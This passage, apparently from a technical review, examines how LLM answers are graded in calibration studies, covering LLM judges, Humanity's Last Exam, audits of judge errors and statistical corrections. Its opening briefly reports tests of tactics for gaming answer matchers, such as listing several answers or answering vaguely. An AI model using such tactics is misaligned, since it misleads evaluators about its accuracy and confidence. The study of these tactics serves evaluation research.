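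The tactics mostly lowered the scores. Yes-or-no marking is harder to exploit than partial scoring. With yes-or-no marking, offering several possible answers turned a wrong mark into a correct one on at most 9.4% of the GPQA questions. When matchers could give partial scores, the same tactic raised the score on 13% to 49% of the questions, although any increase counted as a success.

Gemma 2 2B, the smallest matcher, often gave higher scores to the manipulated answers on GPQA. The paper calls it the only exception, but its own table also shows slight gains with Qwen3 4B.

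A score can fall because an answer is incomplete, rather than because the matcher detected a trick. In the paper's example, the ordinary answer states that the wavelengths are one-ninth of those of hydrogen, while the vague version omits the number, so a matcher would be right to reject it. Khatore and colleagues used the same prompts throughout and did not test tactics that adapt to a particular matcher.

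If such a tactic succeeded, it would make a model's confidence look less informative than it is. Models would use the tactic mainly when unsure, so wrong answers that they had rightly given low confidence would be marked correct. In the toy set of ten answers, accepting one of the wrong answers given with a confidence of 0.4 raises ECE from 0.05 to 0.15 and lowers AUROC from 0.708 to 0.619.

### Using only multiple-choice questions

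Confidence Bench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, keeps the format uniform by using only multiple-choice questions. All 200 have four options, and the model must return a letter and a probability in a fixed structure. This leaves little text to interpret, and the chance of guessing correctly is the same for every question.

Even here, it is unclear how unreadable replies were scored. They should count as random guesses at 25% confidence, but the results table counts only the readable replies for each model. GPT-5 Nano had 488 readable replies out of 600. If its Brier score of 0.133 covers only those, applying the rule to the other 112 would raise it to about 0.143. GPT-5 Low's score would rise from 0.141 to about 0.142, leaving the two models almost level.

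The options may also have helped the models on the quarter of questions that are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models often stated 25% confidence on these but were right far more often than that, while a human tester got 28% right. The researchers treat the models as underconfident. The models may have picked the most plausible option without their stated confidence reflecting how much that helped, which would be the kind of shortcut that Chandak and colleagues found elsewhere.

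The benchmark covers only English questions and stated confidence, not token confidence. It also cannot test confidence in answers that a model must produce itself. Good calibration on listed options is weak evidence of good calibration on those answers, since GPT-4o was well calibrated in Chhikara's comparison only when it was given options.

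## One LLM judge for every item: Humanity's Last Exam and three audits

Confidence Bench leaves out free-text questions to keep its format uniform. Humanity's Last Exam includes both multiple-choice and free-text questions and uses one LLM judge to mark every answer, but the judge's error rates can still differ between the two formats. In three other studies that each relied on a single judge, the researchers audited its verdicts, and the audits suggest how far those rates can differ.

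### The judge's instructions

Phan and colleagues released 2,500 questions, about 600 (24%) of which are multiple-choice with five or more options each. They call the other 76% "exact-match" because the model has to supply one precise answer, but an LLM judge marks these too. In both formats, the model under test writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The judge, a January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini, then receives the question, the response and the correct answer, and fills in four fields.

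| Field | What the judge must write | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted final answer | The final answer in the response, or "None" if there isn't one | A reply that never settles on an answer should count as wrong |
| Reasoning | Why the extracted answer does or doesn't match the correct one, without solving the problem or arguing for another answer | An answer that differs from the reference should count as wrong even if the reference is mistaken |
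| Correct | "Yes" for a match or a number within a small margin of error, "no" for any inconsistency, ambiguity or lack of equivalence | Numbers get some leeway, and doubtful cases count against the model |
| Confidence | The confidence in the response, or 100 if there isn't one | A missing confidence counts as certainty |

The prompt doesn't define a "small margin of error", so o3-mini must judge how close a number has to be. Unlike the extractor xFinder, o3-mini is also given the correct answer when it extracts the model's answer, so the correct answer could influence how it interprets an unclear reply.

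The paper's example verdict shows why a string rule would not be enough. The correct answer is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))), and the model wrote cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The judge used a half-angle identity to show that the two are equal and marked the answer correct. This comparison required trigonometry, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues had argued, for their reasoning benchmark, that comparing an answer with a reference needs no knowledge of the subject.

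### When a response has no confidence

The last field contains the instruction "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available". Suppose 5% of responses omit the confidence and form a group of their own. If *a* is their accuracy and *E* is the root-mean-square calibration error of the other responses, the error for the whole set is

$$E_{\text{all}}=\sqrt{0.95\,E^2+0.05\,(1-a)^2}$$

The table applies this to an invented model and two real ones, using the real models' published errors in place of *E*. Values are in percentage points.

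| Model | *E* | 5% missing, same accuracy as the rest | 5% missing, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated, 10% accuracy | 0 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 44.3% accuracy | 38 | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o, 2.7% accuracy | 89 | 89.4 | 89.6 |

The rule would barely change the score of a very overconfident model, but it would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 20 points. That model's ECE would rise only to 4.5 points, because ECE doesn't square the gaps. The all-wrong case is realistic, because a model that refuses or runs out of space often gives neither an answer nor a confidence.

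Researchers can also leave such responses out or record them as 0. Xi and colleagues did both with Qwen3-14B's verbalized confidence. The model gave a usable score in 98% of replies on TriviaQA but only 85% on a checked version of SimpleQA. The last row below estimates ECE under the Humanity's Last Exam rule, assuming that replies without a score are as accurate as the rest.

| Treatment of missing scores | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | Difference |
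|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.178 | 0.661 | 0.483 |
| Recorded as 0 | 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.363 |
| Recorded as 100 (estimate) | 0.180 | 0.702 | 0.522 |

Each row applies the same rule to both datasets, yet the difference between the datasets ranges from 0.36 to 0.52 across rows. A study with uniform grading therefore also has to report how it treats missing confidence and how often confidence is missing in each dataset.

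### Calibration errors from 2025 to 2026

The first eight rows below are the original results from Phan and colleagues. The last five come from results that Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, had published by 1 May 2026. The original figures for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini cover only the questions without images.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
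|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73% | 82% |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | 80% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
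| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. A model's average confidence can't exceed this sum, because its root-mean-square calibration error is at least the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. These upper limits are about as high for the new models as for the old ones, so the lower calibration errors could come entirely from higher accuracy, without any fall in average confidence.

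Calibration errors had begun to fall by April 2025, when Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had much lower errors than earlier ones. A new judge doesn't explain the later results, because the Scale Labs leaderboard still listed the same version of o3-mini as its judge in July 2026.

As in the example from Lee and colleagues, a single judge can overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. If o3-mini rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 1% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 3% would score 3.7%, and one with a true accuracy of 45% would score 41%. The strong model would look four points more overconfident than it is.

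GPT-4o, not o3-mini, judged the models' answers when contributors submitted their questions. A free-text question could enter the benchmark only if every model tested failed it, but a multiple-choice question could enter even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. A question was more likely to pass this filter if GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct answer or if the reference answer was wrong. Phan and colleagues told human reviewers to look for correct answers that the automatic check had missed, which should have removed some of these cases.

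Some reference answers are probably still wrong. In the final audit, experts disagreed with 15.4% of those they sampled. Phan and colleagues also partly replicated a finding by FutureHouse, a research organisation, that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. If 15.4% of all reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with full confidence would look overconfident by about 15 percentage points, and a judge that followed its instructions could not correct this.

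Uniform grading also doesn't remove the effect of guessing. With five options, random guesses on the multiple-choice questions would be right 20% of the time and add at most 4.8 points to accuracy on the whole exam. That is more than the total score of four of the original models, although the filter removed many questions that models had guessed correctly. The published results are broken down by subject but not by question format, so readers can't tell how much of the error comes from each format.

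### Answers that a string rule can also mark

The Humanity's Last Exam results don't show whether one judge errs equally on both formats. An audit can test this most easily on answers that a program can also mark. In *KCSAT-ML*, a benchmark of Korean university-entrance mathematics, 227 of the 339 main questions have whole-number answers. Models attempted these 227 questions 95,072 times, and GPT-5 judged every reply.

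The 99.31% agreement in the worked example covers only the 70,431 replies (74.1%) in which string rules could find an answer. The judge accepted 351 answers that the rules rejected, and rejected 132 that the rules accepted. This raised accuracy by 0.31 percentage points and makes the judge look lenient, but the number of disagreements depended heavily on how the rules had found the answer.

| Where the rule found the number | Replies | Agreement with the judge |
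|---|---|---|
| The reply was only a number | 10,483 | 99.98% |
| In a box that marks the final answer | 34,499 | 99.95% |
| After a phrase such as "the answer is" | 13,343 | 98.89% |
| On the last line | 12,106 | 97.40% |

The last two rules account for 463 of the 483 disagreements. Typically, the rule took an intermediate number from a long derivation, while the judge used the stated final answer. Most of the 351 "lenient" verdicts were therefore probably correct.

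Agreement was also lower when the models reasoned before answering (99.05%) than when they did not (99.58%). Reasoning made the replies longer, so the program used the two less reliable rules more often. Where the answer stood alone or in a box, agreement was nearly identical in both conditions. In this comparison, the string rules had the unequal error rates.

The other 24,641 replies, in which the rules found no answer, were probably the messiest, and some may have been hard for GPT-5 to grade too. If GPT-5 had misgraded 5% of them and been wrong in every disagreement with the rules, its overall error rate would be 1.8% instead of 0.7%.

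The check also leaves out the 112 questions whose answers are not whole numbers. These answers are mostly fractions and expressions, which are the main reason for using a judge. The check does not compare multiple-choice with open questions either, because the researchers had rewritten the multiple-choice questions to require a short answer.

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) provide that comparison. They studied the confidence of five open models on questions about medical images. Khanmohammadi had led the two earlier studies that matched letters for multiple choice and used a judge for open answers. This time GPT-5-mini judged every response, given the image, the question and the reference answer.

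The researchers first compared the judge with a string rule on all the closed questions, which were either multiple-choice, yes-or-no, or answerable with a short answer from a limited set.

| Dataset | Closed answers | Agreement between judge and string rule |
|---|---|---|
| GMAI-MMBench (multiple choice) | 107,641 | 98.84% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology images) | 16,792 | 93.78% |
| SLAKE (scans and X-rays) | 4,180 | 90.77% |
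| All | 128,613 | 97.91% |

One of the researchers reviewed 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and found the judge right in 91.3% of those reviewed, including all 49 from SLAKE. If the judge and the string rule were right whenever they agreed, the error rate on closed questions would be about 0.18% for the judge and 1.9% for the string rule. On SLAKE alone, the string rule's error rate would be about 9%.

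Mixed grading would therefore have made the closed labels worse in this study. The models could write up to 64 tokens instead of a single letter, and the string rule failed on synonyms, formatting and different ways of naming an option. Its errors would also have been uneven across the three datasets.

### Errors on free-text answers

The judge made more mistakes on free-text answers. The same researcher marked 200 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 96.5% of the verdicts. In six of the seven disagreements, the judge had rejected an answer that the researcher accepted. The researcher was not a medical expert, and no clinician reviewed the labels.

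The judge and the researcher agreed on 97% of the sampled answers for SLAKE and 96% for PATH-VQA, but the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejected, probably differed greatly between the two datasets. Each sample contained 50 answers that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, and in each the researcher accepted three of the rejected ones, or 6%. The judge had rejected 43% of all open answers on SLAKE but 82% on PATH-VQA, so the same 6% represents nearly twice the share of open answers on PATH-VQA, which also had fewer correct answers.

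| Open answers | SLAKE | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the judge | 56.7% | 17.9% |
| Estimated accuracy according to a person | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Implied false rejection rate | 4% | 22% |
| Implied false acceptance rate | 0% | 0.5% |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues estimated the second row by applying the sample's results to all the open answers, and the last two rows follow from it. These estimates are rough because they depend on three rejected answers per dataset. The 95% interval for the 6% runs from 1.3% to 16.5%, so the false rejection rate on PATH-VQA could be between about 6% and 43%.

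These figures suggest that one judge does not err equally on open and closed questions. A model whose average confidence matched its true accuracy would look overconfident by 2.6 points on SLAKE's open questions and 4.6 points on PATH-VQA's, but by at most about 0.2 points on closed ones. The gap between formats on PATH-VQA is close to the 5.1 points that remained in the worked example when one judge graded every item.

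Xi and colleagues had a simpler task, because all four of their datasets ask factual questions with free-text answers. Qwen3-32B graded every answer. The paper describes a manual audit of 700 samples, but people read only the 258 selected by string matching.

The first 200 samples came from all four datasets and contained only one grading error, the one about the football stadiums. People read the 34 cases that string matching had flagged, plus ten others. This method is good at finding wrong answers that the judge accepted, but much weaker at finding correct answers that it rejected, because an unlisted synonym would usually fail the string match too and not be flagged. The judge had rejected about 120 of the 200 answers, and only the ten unflagged cases could have revealed such errors.

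The other 500 samples provide a better test. Xi and colleagues read all 214 answers that did not exactly match a reference or an alias, whatever the judge's verdict, and confirmed 210 of the verdicts. The other four were one clear error (a false rejection caused by a faulty reference), two borderline cases and one "I don't know" that the judge had marked as incorrect instead of as a refusal. All 500 answers came from TriviaQA, though, so the audit gives little information about false rejections on the harder datasets.

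### A difference that one judge leaves in place

Although one judge graded everything, calibration differed greatly between the four datasets. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The probe is the simple classifier that estimates confidence from the model's internal activations. The last column is the sum of accuracy and verbalized ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

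| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, verbalized | ECE, probe | Approximate average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.88 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.80 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.73 |

From TriviaQA to SimpleQA, accuracy fell by 0.66 but stated confidence fell by only about 0.18, so ECE rose by 0.48. The second model, Ministral 3 8B, had a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.247 on TriviaQA and 0.761 on SimpleQA.

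Grading errors are very unlikely to explain a rise this large. For verbalized ECE to be as low on SimpleQA as on TriviaQA, the model's true accuracy would have to be about 0.55, which would mean the judge rejected 88% of the model's correct answers. Nothing in the audit suggests an error rate near that.

The probe provides further evidence, because it was trained only on TriviaQA answers, yet its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.075, so its average confidence there was at most about 0.14. The activations apparently indicated that most of the answers were wrong. The probe's training labels came from the same judge, but labels from TriviaQA could not have trained it to predict that the judge would reject most SimpleQA answers.

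The difference therefore seems real. The model's stated confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions. A study that attributes the difference to some other feature of SimpleQA would still have to control for accuracy.

### Cost, repeatability and changes of judge

A string rule takes almost no compute, while a judge needs a language-model call for every answer. In the medical study, more than 85% of the roughly 149,000 judged answers were to closed questions, so a string rule could have marked most of them, though less accurately.

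A grader can make fewer judge calls by trying exact match first and using the judge only if there is no match. OpenJarvis' *hle_judge*, a third-party program for scoring Humanity's Last Exam, works this way. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, and the judge decides all the other cases, so the labels should be nearly the same as if the judge had marked everything.

The saving depends on how many answers match exactly. Of the 500 TriviaQA answers that Xi and colleagues audited, 286 matched a reference or alias, so the program would have avoided 57% of the calls. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was 6.6%, it would have avoided at most about 7%.

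This procedure is uniform in that every item follows the same steps, but it is partly mixed in practice because the string rule settles most correct multiple-choice letters, while many correct open answers go on to the judge. This matters little for accuracy, but it makes labels for open answers more likely to change if someone repeats the grading.

Unlike a string rule, an LLM judge can give different labels when it is run again. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini on the 200 open answers with the same instructions, 5.5% of its verdicts changed, and agreement with the human labels fell from 96.5% to 93.0%. Two reworded prompts changed 4.0% and 6.0% of the verdicts, no more than repetition alone could explain. Researchers can avoid this variation within a study by saving one set of verdicts and using it for every confidence method, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did.

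Repeated grading could also change scores on Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.), because users can't turn off the randomness in the output of its judge, o3-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 45.90% in Scale AI's February 2026 results and 46.44% in its May results, a difference of 13 or 14 questions. The judge may have changed some verdicts, or the model may have answered the questions again.

Papers that report using an LLM judge on Humanity's Last Exam may also have used different graders, because scoring programs differ. The scorer published by Hazy Research, a Stanford group, uses its own prompt, sets the judge's randomness to zero and returns no label if the call fails. Its users then have to decide whether to repeat the call, drop the answer or count it as wrong.

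Replacing the judge can have a much larger effect than running the same judge twice. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had two other models grade the same 200 open answers.

| Grader | Answers accepted | Agreement with the person | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 52.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 96.5% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 97.0% | 1 | 5 |
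| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 92.0% | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the person almost equally often, but they erred in opposite directions. If the average confidence in these answers were 55%, the tested models would look overconfident by 5 points with GPT-5-mini as judge and underconfident by 4.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash. A majority vote of the three judges agreed with the person on 97.5% of the answers, only one more answer than Claude Sonnet 5 alone.

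Keeping one version of a judge for years, as the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard has done with o3-mini, avoids such jumps. But an old model then has to grade the answers of much stronger ones. It may reject a correct answer written as an unusual but equivalent formula, and stronger models may write such formulas more often. The company that runs the judge can also withdraw it, which would force a change of judge.

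Before changing judges, researchers could have the old and new judges grade the same saved responses to measure how much the change affects accuracy and calibration error for each format. Otherwise, a comparison of results from before and after the change would have the same weakness as mixed grading, even if a single judge graded each set.

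## Correcting scores for the judge's errors

Using one judge for every dataset leaves its errors in the results. A researcher can instead measure the errors and correct for them. People grade a sample of the answers the judge has graded, which shows how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. A formula then estimates the accuracy that perfect grading would have given. Two datasets can then have different graders, provided each has its own correction.

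### Working back to the true accuracy

With *r* as the false rejection rate and *f* as the false acceptance rate, a grader's sensitivity is 1 − *r* and its specificity is 1 − *f*. The formula for observed accuracy in the worked example can be written as *a*_obs = *f* + *a*(1 − *r* − *f*). Solving it for the true accuracy *a* gives

$$a=\frac{a_{\mathrm{obs}}-f}{1-r-f}=\frac{a_{\mathrm{obs}}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

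Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. The correction requires a judge that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

In the worked example, the judge marked 64.5% of the model's open answers correct, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives 0.595/0.85 = 0.70, the true accuracy, so the model's overconfidence is again 0.05.

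Suppose the researcher had checked the judge only on multiple-choice items, where its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99. Applying those rates to the open answers gives 0.635/0.98, or about 0.65. The model would still look overconfident by 0.10, so the correction would remove almost none of the bias.

### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected score is uncertain because the test answers are a sample and because the error rates are themselves estimates. With *n* test answers, *m*₁ labelled answers that are correct and *m*₀ that are wrong, Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

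$$\frac{\dfrac{a_{\mathrm{obs}}(1-a_{\mathrm{obs}})}{n}+a^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}+(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}{(1-r-f)^2}$$

Their confidence interval also includes a slight adjustment for small samples. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals computed from the raw verdicts almost never did.

With 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, half of them for correct answers, the invented model's corrected score has a margin of error of about ±0.062. This is slightly larger than the 0.055 bias that the correction removes.

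The width of the interval also depends on how the labels are divided between correct and wrong answers. When the judge's error rates are low, the interval is shortest if *m*₀/*m*₁ is about (1/*a*_obs − 1)√(*f*/*r*). Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, for example ten correct and ten wrong answers, and using the judge's error rates on that set to divide the remaining labels. Here the rule gives 144 correct answers and 56 wrong ones, which narrows the margin to ±0.057. Nobody knows which answers are correct before labelling them, but a random sample of 200 would come close to this split, with about 140 correct answers.

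Estimating accuracy from the 200 human labels alone gives a margin of ±0.064, so the judge's thousand verdicts add little in this example. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and found none accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

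Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a different correction that makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's score on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one. If people accept 140 of 200 labelled answers and the judge accepts 129, the difference is 0.055, so PPI corrects a judge's score of 0.645 on the large set to 0.70. A refinement called PPI++ takes the human score on the labelled answers and adds λ times the difference between the judge's scores on the large and small sets. If the judge is poor, λ is near zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

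Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples if the labelled answers are a random sample of the same population. The table applies the variance formulas to the invented model, with 1,000 judged answers and a separate random sample of 200 marked by both the judge and people.

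| Method | Bias | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −0.055 | ±0.030 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±0.064 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | about 0 | ±0.057 |
| PPI | 0 | ±0.050 |
| PPI++ | about 0 | ±0.043 |

PPI loses this advantage when the labels come from a dataset of different difficulty. Suppose the judge has the same error rates on a labelled dataset where the true accuracy is 0.5. The judge would accept 47.5% of those answers, so PPI would add only 0.025 to the open-answer score and return 0.67. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still return 0.70, because it takes only the error rates from the labelled data.

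Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for this reason. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled data and the test data, even if accuracy differs. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail if response length, response style or prompt type affects the judge differently in the two datasets. The human audits in the previous section showed that one judge's false rejection rate can differ several-fold between datasets.

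### When error rates come from another model

Reusing the judge's error rates across models saves labelling, and Fiedler tested how inaccurate it can make the corrected scores. In the MMLU-Pro biology comparison mentioned earlier, where Gemma 3 12B was truly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, Fiedler set aside a third of the questions to measure the judge's error rates. The design that needed the least labelling measured these rates on Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct both models' scores. The results below are for Mistral Large as judge.

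| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

The raw verdicts already had the models in the wrong order, and the borrowed correction more than doubled the error. When both models share one pair of error rates, *f* cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, which leaves the observed difference divided by 1 − *r* − *f*. For Qwen's answers the divisor was 0.382, and −0.127/0.382 is about −0.33. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign, so a shared correction cannot repair a reversed ranking. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correction also enlarged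 the reversed difference, from −0.115 to −0.218.

PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead. It uses labels for each model instead of judge error rates measured on another model, which doubles the labelling. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ used labels from another model, the only λ that would keep it unbiased would turn it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Fiedler proposes two diagnostics for spotting such cases in advance:

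- ***J***, or Youden's index, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Because the correction divides by *J*, a low value magnifies every error in the measured rates.
- **Δ*J*** is the difference between the judge's *J* on one model's answers and its *J* on another's. A value far from zero means that the two models should not share error rates.

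In biology, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.094 on Gemma's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's. The interval for Δ*J* ran from −0.456 to −0.125, which is clear evidence that *J* differed between the two models. In mathematics, the interval ran from −0.253 to 0.016, which includes zero. Yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were practically level.

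A Δ*J* of exactly zero would not be enough either, because *J* adds two rates that can change in opposite directions. Suppose a judge has *r* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.05 on one set of answers, and *r* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.10 on another. Its *J* is 0.85 on both, but if the true accuracy on the second set is 0.70, correcting the judge's score with the first set's rates gives 0.76. Researchers therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler also asks them to report both.

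### When error rates come from another dataset

Applying error rates from one dataset to another is the more relevant case for comparisons of calibration. Fiedler's figures for Qwen 2.5 7B allow a small test of this on three MMLU-Pro subjects. The fourth column below applies Mistral Large's error rates on mathematics to every subject. The last two columns use each subject's own labels.

| Subject | True accuracy | Judge's verdicts | Mathematics error rates | Own error rates | PPI++ |
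|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.735 | 0.822 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.749 |
| Biology | 0.718 | 0.826 | 0.766 | 0.577 | 0.665 |
| Law | 0.308 | 0.698 | 0.517 | 0.216 | 0.359 |

In law, the borrowed rates removed less than half of the bias. In biology they did better than the subject's own rates, but only by luck, and no one could have told from the judge's verdicts alone which result to trust. The subject's own rates worked poorly because *J* was only 0.38 in biology and 0.18 in law. A typical grader has reference answers, which this judge lacked, so it should have a higher *J* and a more stable correction.

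Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show more broadly how poorly a judge's record on one benchmark predicts its record on another. They tested 21 judges on three benchmarks in which the judge chooses the better of two responses. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, which records expert preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. Its raw agreement with the labels fell from 84.1% to 66.4%. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three benchmarks.

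The ranks somewhat exaggerate the instability. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had a Cohen's kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, so a small difference could move a judge several places. Choosing between two responses is also a different task from checking an answer against a reference, and the study did not report sensitivity or specificity. The study gives a reason to distrust an agreement figure taken from another dataset, but it cannot show how much error rates change between question-answering datasets.

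A judge's errors can also depend on how good the model under test is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The paper recommends measuring error rates against known correct labels for each pair of model and judge. In a calibration study with several datasets, it is safest to measure them for each dataset as well.

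### Correcting calibration within confidence groups

The corrections so far give one accuracy per dataset. That is enough for overall overconfidence, but ECE needs the accuracy of every confidence group. The method below is an extension of the Rogan–Gladen formula proposed here, not a result from these papers. It measures the judge's error rates *r_b* and *f_b* in each group *b*, corrects that group's accuracy, and only then computes ECE:

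$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{corr}}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{obs},b}-f_b}{1-r_b-f_b}-\mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, come closest to this. They also correct each confidence group, but they use a single pair of error rates per annotator, and they list as a limitation the assumption that those rates do not vary with confidence. In their experiment on census income data, where simulated annotators met that assumption, the classifiers had an average ECE of 0.066 before recalibration. Recalibrating each group to the uncorrected labels raised it to 0.092, while using corrected labels lowered it to 0.008.

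There is evidence that the assumption can fail for LLM judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), the paper behind the EMBER benchmark, added confident or hesitant phrases to answers without changing their content. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's answers, its sensitivity was 91.2% for confident wording and 73.7% for hesitant wording, and its specificity was 83.3% for confident wording and 88.6% for hesitant wording. The phrases had almost no effect on human judges. Datta and Baitalik found no penalty for hesitant wording with GPT-4o mini and simpler sentences, so researchers would have to check their own judge.

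Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 confident answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 500 hesitant ones with a stated confidence of 0.5, and the judge has GPT-4o's error rates from that study. Across all 1,000 answers, the judge's sensitivity is 0.849 and its specificity is 0.877.

| | Confident group | Hesitant group | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 0.838 | 0.426 | 0.069 |
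| Corrected with pooled error rates | 0.983 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| Corrected with each group's error rates | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 |

The pooled correction gives the correct overall accuracy, 0.70, but makes ECE worse than no correction. It raises the confident group's estimated accuracy too far, because the judge was already lenient there, and lowers the hesitant group's when it should raise it.

A similar correction works for the Brier score. Because a label *y* is 0 or 1, (*p* − *y*)² equals *p*² + (1 − 2*p*)*y*, so a researcher can replace *y* in the second expression with (*s* − *f_b*)/(1 − *r_b* − *f_b*), where *s* is the judge's 0-or-1 verdict. Individual replacement values can fall below 0 or above 1, but their average is right if the error rates are right. For AUROC, the corrected accuracies give estimates of how many answers in each group are correct and wrong. These estimates are enough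 to compare answers from different groups, but not to rank answers within a group.

Some methods for estimating overall scores already correct by group. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) divides items into groups and chooses a separate λ for each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise has a version for judges whose performance is uneven. Either method could group items by confidence.

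### Labels for two datasets with ten groups each

A study of two datasets, each with ten confidence groups, needs 20 separate corrections. Suppose that in every group the true accuracy is 0.70, the invented judge's error rates apply, and the number of judged answers is very large. The table shows roughly how many human labels the whole study would need to reach a given margin in every group.

| 95% margin in each group | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen formula | PPI++ |
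|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 1,610 | 820 | 540 |
| ±0.05 | 6,450 | 3,290 | 2,180 |

The Rogan–Gladen column comes to about 41 or 164 labels per group.

Even these margins leave a noticeable error in ECE. The formula adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs, so random errors in different groups do not cancel. With a margin of ±0.10 in every group, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.04 on average, and with ±0.05, about 0.02. Hanada and Futami's simulations had the same problem on a smaller scale, with estimates off by 0.013 to 0.020 on average when the true ECE was zero and there were 8,000 examples.

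The table's figures also apply only to datasets with far more answers than many benchmarks contain. If each dataset has 1,000 answers, a group has about 100, fewer than the 164 labels that the formula requires for the narrower margin. People could mark all 2,000 answers with fewer labels than that correction requires, and the study would not need a judge. Correcting every group makes sense only when the datasets contain many more answers than people can label.

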